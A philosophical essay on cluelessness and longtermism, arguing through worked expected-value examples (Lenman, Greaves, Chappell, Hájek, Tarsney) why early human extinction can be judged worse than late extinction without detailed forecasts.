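# Judging human extinction without predicting the long-run future in detail

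## Judging acts whose later effects cannot be traced

Cluelessness, in moral philosophy, is the condition of having no adequate basis for saying which of two acts has the better total consequences. Most acts seem to leave us clueless, because their effects continue for centuries and nobody can trace them. Human extinction looks like an exception. If humanity could end either 30 years from now (early extinction) or 100,030 years from now (late extinction), most people would probably judge early extinction far worse. They would do so without knowing whether the extra 100,000 years would contain a long peace, several hundred wars, or illnesses and religions unknown today.

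We can safely guess that most people would judge this way. *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* (Warren, 2019) makes a related comparison, between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Most of us rate the second as worse, but we tend to ignore the long run when we judge by gut feeling. So the popularity of the verdict on early extinction is weak evidence for it, and the verdict needs an argument.

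Not knowing the details of the long-run future is a far bigger problem for judging ordinary acts than for judging human extinction. Choosing between two acts by their consequences requires counting every consequence, including those that occur after everyone now alive has died. There are good reasons to think that these later consequences are very large and impossible to trace.

### How a small act changes who exists

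In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys. They hold up a car, or fail to hold one up, so its driver gets home a few seconds earlier or later, which changes the timing of other people's days in turn. Some of these strangers were going to conceive a child that day. If the timing of conception changes by a few seconds, a different sperm almost certainly fertilises the egg, and a different child is conceived.

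The British philosopher Derek Parfit emphasized this fragility in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. As the New Statesman (2020) explains, each of us comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a slightly later conception would have produced somebody else.

The change then spreads. The child grows up, takes a job, delays other people in traffic and perhaps has children. Everything this person does that the other child would not have done results from the pause at the kerb. With each generation, more people are born who would not otherwise have existed, and many of the differences between one life and another matter more than helping one person cross the road.

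Greaves rejects J. J. C. Smart's 1973 proposal that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond, a view G. E. Moore had come close to in 1903, because an act changes which people are born and those changes multiply. The predictable part of an act's effects may well fade, a process called washing out, but that doesn't help anyone determine the total effect.

Unforeseen good and bad effects will almost certainly cancel in part, but random walks show that what remains can still outweigh the good done at the kerb. If a walker steps left or right at each toss of a coin, the average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is about 800 steps after a million tosses and about 8,000 after a hundred million. Suppose each unforeseen effect is one step, equal in size to the good done at the kerb. The sum of a million such effects will usually be much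 larger than that good, and it is as likely to be bad as to be good. The chance that helping the old lady turns out better, over all of time, than walking past her is therefore close to 50%.

### Lenman's argument

James Lenman built an objection on this in his article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). His target is consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The Cluelessness Objection* (2023), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

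1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of any of our acts will be.
2. According to consequentialism, the long-term effects determine what we ought to do. So if consequentialism is true, we have no idea what we ought to do.
3. An adequate ethical theory must guide action, so it cannot rest on reasons that lie beyond our knowledge.

It follows that consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory.

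The story about conception supports premise 1. Lenman's own example is a doctor who, centuries ago, saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. According to premise 2, such effects, over thousands of years, are far larger than anything the doctor could have foreseen. Premise 3 is a claim about what a moral theory is for.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, presents a harsher version of the argument in nine steps. Starting the Holocaust changed, on an enormous scale, who later came to exist. Its consequences over all of time are as untraceable as those of anyone else's acts, so a consequentialist can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But it is perfectly clear that he did, so consequentialism is false. This version is harder to dismiss because it does not need the premise about guidance.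 However, it assumes that consequentialism is a theory about *actual* consequences, and most consequentialists reject that assumption.

Effects that cannot be traced are a problem for other moral theories as well as consequentialism. Almost every moral theory gives consequences some weight, as both Greaves and Chappell point out, and any theory that does so needs a way to compare them.

### Expected value

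The usual reply is that an agent should go by expected value, the average of an act's possible values, each weighted by its probability. Chappell compares a 10% chance of saving a million lives with the certainty of saving one.

- The gamble: 0.10 × 1,000,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 100,000 lives
- The sure rescue: 1.00 × 1 = 1 life

The gamble has a far higher expected value, even though the sure rescue will turn out better nine times out of ten. The random walk shows only that an act has a 50% chance of turning out best, which does not determine whether it has the higher expected value.

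Back to the old lady. Suppose that helping her is worth 1 unit, and that one of the many things that might follow is a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, at a cost of 1,000,000 units. Let *p* be the probability of the dictator if we help her and *q* the probability if we walk past. The expected value of helping, minus that of walking past, is

1 − 1,000,000 × (*p* − *q*).

If *p* and *q* are equal, the dictator cancels out of the sum, however likely he is, and the answer is 1. Unknown effects can therefore dominate what actually happens without affecting the comparison. But even a tiny difference between *p* and *q* can change the answer. If helping the old lady makes the dictator more likely by two in a million, the answer is −1, and it is better not to help her.

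Chappell reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Lenman distinguishes the "visible" consequences of an act from the "invisible" ones, which nobody could know. Chappell argues that if the invisible consequences are unknowable, they give us no reason for or against the act, so the visible ones should decide the matter. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, even though we don't know how the act will affect the next ten thousand years.

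Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied generally, the principle produces contradictions. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that every cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* if you divide them into *n* separate colours.

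Greaves concedes the contradiction but denies that it matters here. A rule that fails in general can still hold for a narrower class of cases, and the case of the old lady seems to belong to such a class. For every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Being 90% confident in one of these stories over the other would be arbitrary. Medicine relies on similar reasoning whenever the analysis of a trial starts from a "flat" assumption about which treatments work. Greaves admits that *Cluelessness* does not state the narrower rule exactly. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion on bleaker grounds. It argues that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that anyone who gives it up also gives up practical rationality as a whole, which is a more serious problem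 than losing consequentialism.

Two more of Lenman's objections are easier to answer. He held that the foreseeable reason to save a life is extremely weak compared with the unforeseeable stakes, a drop in the ocean. But the value of a life doesn't depend on what else is at stake, and Chappell replies that what matters is the size of the drop. Lenman also called it sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from ignorance like one that comes from knowing an act is trivial. The two cases do differ, and Chappell locates the difference in our attitudes. When we are ignorant, we should be far more anxious and wish much more strongly for information, but this gives us no reason to choose differently.

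One can also dispute the other premises. Against premise 1, Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better results, so we can recommend strategies without tracing the effects of single acts. Against premise 3, Chappell imagines a magic lever that you must push left or right. The fate of the world depends on which way you push it, and you have no clue which way is safe. Morality cannot help you choose, but it would be very odd to conclude that the fate of the world does not matter.

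### Simple and complex cluelessness

The reply from expected value works because the unknown effects are symmetrical between the acts and so cancel in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and the old lady is the standard case. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect one act to have substantially better long-run effects than the other, specific reasons to expect it to have substantially worse ones, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

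Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, charity evaluators consistently ranked it at or near the top for good done per dollar. The standard calculation counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may have children later. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Even if the population does end up larger, there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. In 2015, Emily Clough raised a separate, political worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide fewer of their own and citizens may stop demanding them.

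An argument that nets strain the environment by increasing the population does not become an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion when "nets" is replaced with "no nets". The considerations on the two sides differ in kind, and no version of the principle of indifference justifies treating them as balanced.

Suppose, for illustration, that a batch of nets has a direct benefit of 1 and a population effect of either +10 or −10. If *r* is the probability that the population effect is good, the expected value of the nets is 1 + 10*r* − 10(1 − *r*), or 20*r* − 9. That is +1 if *r* is 0.5, +3 if it is 0.6 and −1 if it is 0.4. Someone who has read everything on population and still cannot say whether *r* is nearer 0.4 or 0.6 does not know whether the nets do good in expectation. Complex cluelessness therefore remains a threat after simple cluelessness has been resolved. The calculation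 also leaves out effects that nobody has thought of, a further problem that philosophers call unawareness.

Chappell's answer to this is less convincing than his answer to Lenman. He puts the burden on the sceptic, saying that we may reasonably keep the initial estimate of one life saved until someone shows how to revise it. This may be sensible advice for a small donor with no prospect of resolving the population question. But the estimate was justified by the claim that we knew of nothing relevant except the child. Once we have good reason to expect a large population effect of uncertain value, leaving it out amounts to assuming that its net value is zero, and nobody has given a reason to believe that.

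A tougher-minded response is to pick a value for *r* and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but it has some awkward results. As she told Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, two people with the same goals but different arbitrary numbers could spend money working against each other, one to raise the future population and the other to lower it. The main alternative is an imprecise credence, a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities rather than a single number, but this has its own difficulties.

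Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Greaves observes that a government deciding whether to go to war, or a student choosing a degree, also faces reasons that cannot be weighed against each other, yet most people in such positions decide without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors make too much of their discomfort. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, by contrast, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would put even the case of the old lady back in doubt. Her case still seems secure, because the possible good and bad later effects match almost perfectly. It is less clear how many real decisions resemble it, since choices that people deliberate about usually come with some specific reasons to expect lasting effects.

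### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what we should do now. A strong version, which Greaves developed with the philosopher William MacAskill, holds that in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best in expectation is among the small set with the best effects on the very long run. The timescale is closer to a million years than to ten. The argument for this view is mostly arithmetic. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Greaves gives 10^15 as a plausible rough average for the number of future people across many scenarios, including some in which humanity settles other star systems. An act that raised this number by one part in ten billion would add 100,000 people in expectation. If more good lives make the world better, few other uses of the same resources could do as much good.

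An act that *lowered* the number of future people by one part in ten billion would mean 100,000 fewer people in expectation. This makes complex cluelessness a pressing problem for longtermists. A population that large magnifies mistakes as much as successes, so they need to know the direction of very distant effects, which complex cluelessness puts in doubt.

Greaves denies that this is an objection to longtermism in particular. A donor who buys bednets and cares about the future faces the same problem of untraceable consequences, and cluelessness widens the range of possible results without predictably lowering their value. That seems right, but even if the distant effects are impossible to weigh, the bednet donor can still try to defend the nets by pointing to the children they protect, as Chappell does. That defence isn't available to a project justified entirely by effects thousands of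 years away.

Longtermists therefore look for acts whose distant effects they can predict at least in broad outline, and they have found few. Hutchinson (2026) is sympathetic to longtermism, but in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* she finds it extremely hard to see how anything we do now could predictably change the world trillions of years from now. The clearest exception she can name is preventing human extinction.

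## What the argument claims and what the example compares

Extinction seems easier to judge than other distant effects because it is a coarse outcome, meaning that many detailed histories fit its description. "No humans are alive in year 31" is true whether a virus or a war killed the last people, and regardless of who they were. According to the argument, the difference between this outcome and its opposite is so large that we can rank them without knowing the details of either. The example of early and late extinction is meant to illustrate this, but it contains two comparisons, and only one can justify the verdict.

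### A state and a sum

One comparison concerns the state of the world on a given date, such as year 100,000. Humans exist then if humanity ends in year 100,030, but not if it ends in year 30. We know this without forecasting any wars, religions or illnesses, because it follows almost directly from the descriptions of the two outcomes.

The other comparison is between two sums. Add up everything good and bad that ever happens in each world. Late extinction adds all the life that people live between year 30 and year 100,030. If the population stays at 8 billion, that is

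8 × 10^9 people × 10^5 years = 8 × 10^14 person-years,

where a person-year is one year of one person's life. At 80 years each, this makes 10^13 lives, or ten trillion.

| Year | Humans alive if extinction is early | Humans alive if extinction is late | Extra person-years so far with late extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0 |
| 1,000 | none | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^12 |
| 100,000 | none | 8 billion | about 8 × 10^14 |
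| 200,000 | none | none | 8 × 10^14 |

By year 200,000, humans are extinct in both worlds. The state of the world on that date gives no reason to prefer late extinction, yet the total number of lives still differs by ten trillion. Similarly, a girl who dies at 5 and a woman who dies at 90 are both dead a century after their births, but nobody concludes that it made no difference when they died. So we have to judge early extinction by the total. The state of the world matters because it explains how the difference gets so large. Each year that humans are missing from one world but alive in the other adds 8 billion person-years to the difference.

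The comparison doesn't depend much on the figure of 8 billion. With only 100 million people, the extra years would still contain 125 billion lives. The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewed in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), thought the most likely future was an average of about 10 billion people on Earth, for centuries but for less than 50,000 years. That would be at most about six trillion lives. The comparison depends far more on what a year of life is worth. Person-years measure only the quantity of life, and if the average year were bad for the person living it, the same ten trillion lives would count against late extinction.

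The sums also include what happens to other animals. The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* uses this in its "Dolphin Argument". Suppose we are bound to destroy ourselves within 10,000 years. Earth with humans and other thriving species is worth X per year, Earth without humans is worth X/100, and Earth after a catastrophe we caused is worth X/200. The argument is that it would then be better to die out peacefully now by having no more children.

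Whether that follows depends on how long the other animals last. If humanity survives another 10,000 years, the gain is 0.99X per year, or 9,900X in all. After the catastrophe, the damaged planet loses X/200 per year compared with the undamaged one, so the loss overtakes the gain after 1.98 million years. Earth should stay habitable for complex life for much longer than that. But life has recovered from earlier mass extinctions in about ten million years, and if it did so again, the total loss would be at most 50,000X. That is enough to outweigh 10,000 more years of humanity, but not 100,000 more, which are worth 99,000X.

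These values are invented, and someone who gave dolphins a larger share would get a different answer. Humanity could also go extinct in gentle or terrible ways, so the example isolates the effect of timing only if both extinctions happen in the same way.

### From outcomes to acts

The example ranks two outcomes, but people choose between acts, which make outcomes more or less likely. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story about cluelessness, includes a button that would make humanity vanish instantly and with certainty. Most of its characters are confident that nobody should press it. One reader objected that the description of the act already includes its long-term consequences. If the button were only labelled as catastrophic, and the label might be false, we would be guessing about the consequences again. The reader is right, and the example of early and late extinction has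 the same limitation, so applying it to real acts requires probabilities.

Call early extinction E, and call everything else survival, which means only that humanity gets past year 30. Let P(E|a) be the probability of early extinction if we do act a. Let V(E) and V(survival) be the expected total value of the world, over all of time, given each outcome. Then the expected value of a is

EV(a) = P(E|a) × V(E) + (1 − P(E|a)) × V(survival),

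which we can rearrange as

EV(a) = V(survival) − P(E|a) × (V(survival) − V(E)).

The same equation holds for another act, b. When we subtract one from the other, the V(survival) at the front cancels, and the advantage of a over b is

[P(E|b) − P(E|a)] × (V(survival) − V(E)).

An act's advantage is how much it reduces the probability of early extinction, multiplied by how much worse early extinction is than survival. Suppose survival means the example's ten trillion lives, each worth 1, and early extinction is worth 0. An act that lowers the probability of early extinction by one in a million then has an advantage of 10^−6 × 10^13, or ten million lives.

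The derivation makes a substantial assumption by using the same V(E) and the same V(survival) for both acts. It assumes that, given extinction or given survival, the choice of act makes no further difference to expected value. The acts can still lead to different histories. Choosing a over b will change who is born for the rest of time, but the formula still holds if these changes are as likely to be good as bad, as they are when someone helps an old lady across the road. The assumption fails when we have some reason to expect one act to lead to a better or worse kind of survival.

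Surveillance is a realistic case. On Conversations with Tyler, Rob Wiblin suggested it could stop small groups from using extremely destructive weapons, and Cowen worried that it corrupts rulers. Suppose, for illustration, that mass surveillance cuts the probability of early extinction from 2% to 1%. If early extinction is worth 0 and survival 100, the formula gives surveillance an advantage of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Now suppose surveillance also makes the surviving society slightly worse, so survival is worth 98 with it and 100 without it.

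- With surveillance: 0.99 × 98 = 97.02
- Without surveillance: 0.98 × 100 = 98

Surveillance is now the worse choice, even though it halves the risk. The simple formula left out the probability of survival under act a multiplied by the difference a makes to the value of survival. Here that correction is 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98, and adding it to the original advantage of 1 gives −0.98. A similar correction applies if the acts also lead to better or worse kinds of extinction.

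These corrections matter even when they are small, because a side effect on the surviving world is multiplied by a probability close to 1, while the benefit of avoiding extinction is multiplied by the change in risk, which is usually tiny. If an act lowers the risk by one in a million, a side effect that makes the surviving future worse by about one part in a million cancels the benefit. This is true however valuable the future is, because its value multiplies both the benefit and the side effect.

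The condition can also fail in a way that counts against preventing a disaster. A passenger in *The Train to Arbitraryland* compares extinction risks to forest fires, because putting out every small fire can leave a forest more vulnerable to a large one. Likewise, people who survived an attempt to wipe them out might be better at preventing the next one. Suppose stopping the attempt leaves a future worth 100, survivors of a failed attempt would have a future worth 130, and there are no other risks. If the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, letting it go ahead has an expected value of 130 × (1 − *q*).

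A hostile superintelligent AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone gives an expected value of 13, so we should obviously stop it. A nuclear attack with a 1% chance gives 128.7, which would make stopping it a mistake. The answer changes when the chance of extinction falls below about 23%. A value of 130 seems far too high for the future after a failed attempt, since it has to include the deaths and destruction the attempt caused. But the less likely a disaster is to kill everyone, the more the case for preventing it depends on what the survivors would do afterwards, which is much harder to predict than extinction.

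### Large, lasting and clear in sign

We can judge extinction because its effect on value is large and lasting, and because we can tell whether that effect is good or bad. Being a broad outcome is not enough. "An even number of humans are alive in year 31" is also broad, since countless histories fit it, but nobody has a reason to care about it. Calling an outcome "broad" tends to obscure the differences between size, duration and whether we can tell good from bad, and an outcome can lack any one of these.

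A pandemic that kills a billion people is large and clearly bad, but its effect on population size may not last. If the population starts a billion short and closes the gap at a steady rate over 200 years, the loss is 10^11 person-years. Because the gap closes, this loss is 8,000 times smaller than the one in the example.

If a fire destroys the only copy of a good but minor play, the loss is clearly bad and permanent, but it is small. Almost any other difference between two futures would outweigh it, even if we add it up over 100,000 years.

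Genetically engineering human motives could have large and lasting effects, but it is unclear whether they would be good or bad. In the same interview, Wiblin pointed out that parents might choose children too peaceful to kill one another, which could bring the risk of extinction close to zero. But the same technology could make people so passive that they would permanently accept domination. Cowen thought most people should be "deeply agnostic" about it, and somewhat worried.

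Outcomes other than extinction can have all three properties. Wiblin's example was a worldwide totalitarian government that used surveillance to keep itself in power. It would be large, lasting and clearly bad, even though billions of people would be alive throughout. So the three properties don't guarantee that survival is good.

The clear sign is the property that critics of the argument are most likely to dispute. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on cluelessness, thinks that coarse descriptions are exactly what prevents us from comparing acts. Richard Yetter Chappell sets out his reasoning in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), roughly as follows:

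- To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need an argument that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such argument in either direction.
- Our understanding of any two acts is that coarse, if only because of unawareness.

So we are never justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. DiGiovanni would reject putting a single number on V(survival) − V(E). If we can say only that it lies between −20 and +100, then reducing the risk by 1% is worth between −0.2 and +1, and we can't tell from the formula whether reducing the risk is good or bad.

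Chappell replies that we should be more confident that the conclusion is false than that these premises are all true. We can reasonably expect, for instance, that starting a nuclear war would be worse than not starting one. A commenter asked him to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who guesses the opposite, because the survivors might be more peaceful or because aliens with better values might take our place. The commenter asked why we should trust Chappell's guess over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that no procedure can settle this. He said one could equally ask why anyone should trust induction, and that in the end we have to judge which claims are more credible.

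That is a fair reply to general scepticism, but nuclear war is not the best example to support it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and their later history is the kind of detail that nobody can predict. Extinction would leave none, so nobody could hope that survivors would learn from the experience. The suggestion about aliens would still apply, and it needs a separate answer.

### Whether an unchosen act has a history

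People often argue against extinction without using probabilities, by claiming that things would have gone better if we had acted differently. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that we should be suspicious of such claims because there is often no fact about exactly which history an unchosen act would have produced.

Hájek imagines that you could help an old lady across the road or go to the pub, and that you help her. The help has consequences, but the trip to the pub has none because it never happened, so to compare the two we have to ask what *would* have happened if you had gone. Suppose that the world contains real chance, and that someone would have tossed a coin later that evening. Hájek says it is false that the coin would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails, because it might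 have landed either way. The same goes for statements about which ticket would have won the next lottery, and which children would have been conceived in every later generation. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory calls such statements indeterminate instead of false, but they are not true on either view.

Removing chance does not help much. Even if the laws of nature and the exact state of the world at one moment fix everything that happens afterwards, "you go to the pub" doesn't specify whether you enter 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and that difference might determine whether later generations include new Einsteins or new Hitlers. We could describe the act down to the millisecond, but then you could no longer choose it, because nobody can control their movements that precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. Even a perfect description of your movements would leave out the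 rest of the world, which also affects what happens next.

This problem differs from cluelessness, which is ignorance of a fact, because Hájek thinks there is no fact to know. Some philosophers hold that for every possible act there is a basic truth about the whole history that would have followed. The idea goes back to medieval theologians who thought that God knew such truths. Hájek takes the view seriously but rejects it, because nothing that exists or happens in the actual world seems able to make such claims true. Accepting the view is a large metaphysical commitment to make just to be able to say that a different choice would have turned out better.

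Making the consequent, the "would" part of the statement, coarse helps when the statement is about the state of the world. For example, "If humanity had ended in year 30, no humans would exist in year 100,000" doesn't require any particular history. However we had died out, and whatever happened to the planet afterwards, we would almost certainly still be gone.

The word "almost" matters to Hájek, who told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation where Wiblin hosts a podcast, that a statement of this kind is true only if the consequent has a chance of exactly 1. By that standard, even "if I let go of this cup, it would fall" is false, because a freak gust of air might hold it up. The statement about extinction is strictly false too, since there is presumably some tiny chance that somebody would recreate humans from preserved DNA. But Hájek accepts that we can assert and reason with such statements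 when the chance is close enough to 1, and here it seems to be.

The comparison of sums is harder to defend. The claim "If humanity had lasted until year 100,030, the total value would have been greater" doesn't specify whether the extra 100,000 years would have been years of flourishing, misery or something in between. Hájek argues that there are not even moderate bounds on the total value that would have followed a trip to the pub, and the same reasoning applies to 100,000 more years of human history.

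A coarse consequent also fails for acts that work by chance, as most attempts to prevent extinction do. Suppose that a psychopath connects a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. The outcome is coarse and would be almost immediate, but before the toss it isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected the device, since they might or might not. If we judge acts only by what would happen, we miss what is wrong with this one. Connecting the device would certainly expose everybody to a terrible risk. Even if that is bad in itself, it is less bad than dying, so counting only the risk still understates how wrong the act is.

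Hájek's remedy is to use expected consequences. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but each possible consequence can still have a probability given that act. If connecting the device gives early extinction a probability of 1/2, and leaving it alone gives it a probability of about 0, then leaving it alone has an expected value higher by half of V(survival) − V(E). The formula already uses expected consequences, so his objection doesn't apply to it. But the objection means we can't say history would have gone better if humanity had survived, only that survival has the higher expected value.

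Probabilities are also less sensitive to small details than histories are. Hájek illustrates this with a Galton board, an upright board with rows of pegs that balls bounce through as they fall. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but moving the release point to the left moves the whole pile of balls to the left. He thinks we can often know in the same way that one act has a higher expected value than another, without knowing either value. His example compares giving to Oxfam with serial killing, which is among the easiest such comparisons to make.

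When Wiblin proposed averaging over the many ways somebody might go to the pub, Hájek told 80,000 Hours that this was a big improvement, but that it made the moral theory depend on theories of probability and expected value, with all their problems. He also grants that our probabilities may be too imprecise to rank some pairs of acts. So a milder form of DiGiovanni's worry remains, which applies only in hard cases.

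### The premises

To get from the example to a conclusion about what to do, the argument needs six premises.

1. **Extinction lasts.** Once there are no humans, there are very unlikely to be any again. If humans came back after a few centuries, the gap between the two sums would stop growing, as it does after the pandemic.

2. **Avoiding early extinction buys long survival.** The example simply stipulates another 100,000 years. If a different disaster would kill everyone in year 60 anyway, getting past year 30 gains 2.4 × 10^11 person-years, or three billion lives instead of ten trillion.

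3. **Nothing comparable fills the gap.** A replacement civilisation, made up of another species, aliens or machines, might take the place humanity would have had. If its members lived equally good lives in similar numbers, V(E) would be close to V(survival), and little would be lost overall.

4. **The years gained are good in expectation.** If they are bad enough to make V(survival) lower than V(E), the formula favours whichever act makes early extinction *more* likely.

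5. **Unknown effects do not outweigh them.** Cowen hopes that a large enough benefit will stand out above the "froth" of uncertainty. For that to work here, the possibilities we haven't thought of must not reverse the sign of V(survival) − V(E), and they must not favour one act over the other by enough to cancel its advantage.

6. **Some available act predictably changes the probability.** If we can't tell whether anything we do raises or lowers P(E), the formula gives us no reason to choose one act over another. Early extinction could still be by far the worse outcome, but knowing that would not help us decide what to do.

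## Why extinction lasts when most effects fade

The argument depends on the effects of extinction lasting, and few effects do. One government cuts a tax, for example, and the next one raises it again. A company invents a drug, but a rival would have invented something similar a few years later. Both actions make a real difference, but the difference soon ends.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider the possibility that the effects of nearly everything we do fade in this way, which they call the washing-out hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the difference in expected value between two acts shrinks so fast over time that which act is better depends on the near future. In the 2019 version of the paper, they regard this as the most serious objection to strong longtermism. The hypothesis concerns only the effects we can predict, since the actual effects go on multiplying.

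How much of an act's good comes in the far future depends largely on whether its effects fade. If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, its expected future is at least 10 million years, which is 100,000 times as long as the next century. An act that made every one of those years slightly better could easily do most of its good in the far future. But if the benefit halves every 50 years, three quarters of it comes in the first century, however long civilisation lasts.

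### Persistent states

Some effects last because the world gets stuck. Greaves and MacAskill imagine all the conditions that the world could be in at a single moment, and treat history as a path through them. Once the world enters certain groups of these conditions, we should expect it to stay within that group for an extremely long time. Greaves and MacAskill first called such a group an "attractor state", and switched to "persistent state" in the 2021 version of *The case for strong longtermism*.

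If two persistent states differ greatly in value, and we can change the probability of ending up in one or the other, the effect of doing so won't fade quickly. The main example is human extinction and human survival, although survival is less stable. The example fits the argument a little awkwardly, because the argument describes a world that has not yet entered either state. Humans already exist, so we can change the chance of leaving the survival state.

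Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it. A law lasts only while officials enforce it, a dictatorship needs loyal police and a successor, and a religion needs parents who teach it to their children. Any of these people can fail or change their minds. After extinction, no humans are left to reverse it, and the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny.

*Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that assessing an attractor state does not require a detailed forecast of the far future. The world could enter some of these states soon, so we need to predict only whether it will enter one and whether it will stay there.

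### How long a difference has to last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney works out how persistent an effect must be to outweigh a more certain benefit today. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to buy vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries, which saves about 333 lives. At 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in good health) per life, that is about 10,000 QALYs. The other is to fund pandemic research in the hope of making humanity more likely to survive the next 1,000 years.

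If the research succeeds, civilisation exists in 1,000 years when it otherwise would not. This difference lasts until something cancels it, which Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or, if humanity had died out, another civilisation could have arisen in its place. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years.

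If nullifying events occur at a constant expected rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At one event per 100,000 years, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting a million. The rate therefore works like a discount on future value, even though Tarsney gives people in the distant future the same moral weight as people alive today.

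In his steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and each year of survival is worth the same amount, *v*. If *p* is the increase in the probability of surviving the first 1,000 years, and *T* is the time after which nobody could survive anyway, the expected value of the research is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *p* × *v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*.

Tarsney sets *v* at 6 billion QALYs per year and *T* at 500 million years. To estimate *p*, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it spent all its working hours for 1,000 years on that goal. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of those hours, so he sets *p* at 2 × 10^−14, which he thinks is almost certainly far too pessimistic.

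For example, if the nullifying rate is 10^−5 per year, the average wait for a nullifying event is 100,000 years, the same as the gap between early and late extinction. Since *rT* is then 5,000, the term in brackets is practically 1.

- Value at stake: 6 × 10^9 QALYs per year × 10^5 years = 6 × 10^14 QALYs
- Expected value of the research: 2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^14 = 12 QALYs

A million dollars spent on the vitamins does more than 800 times as much expected good as the same amount spent on the research. The research does worse because a million dollars has so little chance of affecting the outcome. The comparison doesn't show that extinction matters less than we thought, because 600 trillion QALYs are still at stake.

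Tarsney's cubic growth model gives a very different answer. Here humanity begins to settle other stars in 1,000 years, expanding in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The settled region is a growing sphere, so the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time. If *w* is the value per star per year and *n*(*t*) is the number of settled stars, the formula becomes

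EV = *p* × ∫₀ᵀ (*v* + *w* × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

With Tarsney's figure for the density of stars in the Milky Way, *n*(*t*) is about 9.2 × 10^−8 × *t*³, or 92 million stars after 100,000 years. The integral of *t*³ × e^(−*rt*) is close to 6/*r*⁴. At the same rate of 10^−5, the research is now worth

2 × 10^−14 × (3 × 10^8) × (9.2 × 10^−8) × (6 × 10^20) ≈ 330 million QALYs,

which is 33,000 times as much as the vitamins. The fourth power of *r* explains why this version is so sensitive to persistence. While humanity is still spreading through the Milky Way, making nullifying events ten times rarer makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable.

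| Nullifying events per year | Average wait | Research, if humanity stays on Earth | Research, if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 1,000 years | 0.12 QALYs | 3.4 QALYs |
| 10^−4 | 10,000 years | 1.2 QALYs | 33,000 QALYs |
| 10^−5 | 100,000 years | 12 QALYs | 330 million QALYs |
| 10^−6 | 1 million years | 120 QALYs | 470 billion QALYs |

In the growth model, the research beats the vitamins if these events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible and the second extremely demanding.

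However, the second threshold depends heavily on his pessimism about *p*. If spending $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and future civilisation on Earth is worth 100 times as much per year as today's, the threshold rises to 0.006, which even a rather fragile civilisation could meet.

Nobody knows the true rate, and this uncertainty makes effects more likely to last than the average rate implies. Suppose that *r* is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in a million. A difference then has an almost 50% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, because it very probably survives if the lower rate is the true one. Using the average of the two rates, about one in 200, would wrongly give it practically no chance. Tarsney uses similar reasoning to defend the research. If we assign a one-in-a-million chance that space is settled and the rate is 10^−6, that possibility alone is worth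 about 470,000 QALYs. He is uneasy about letting such small probabilities decide the question.

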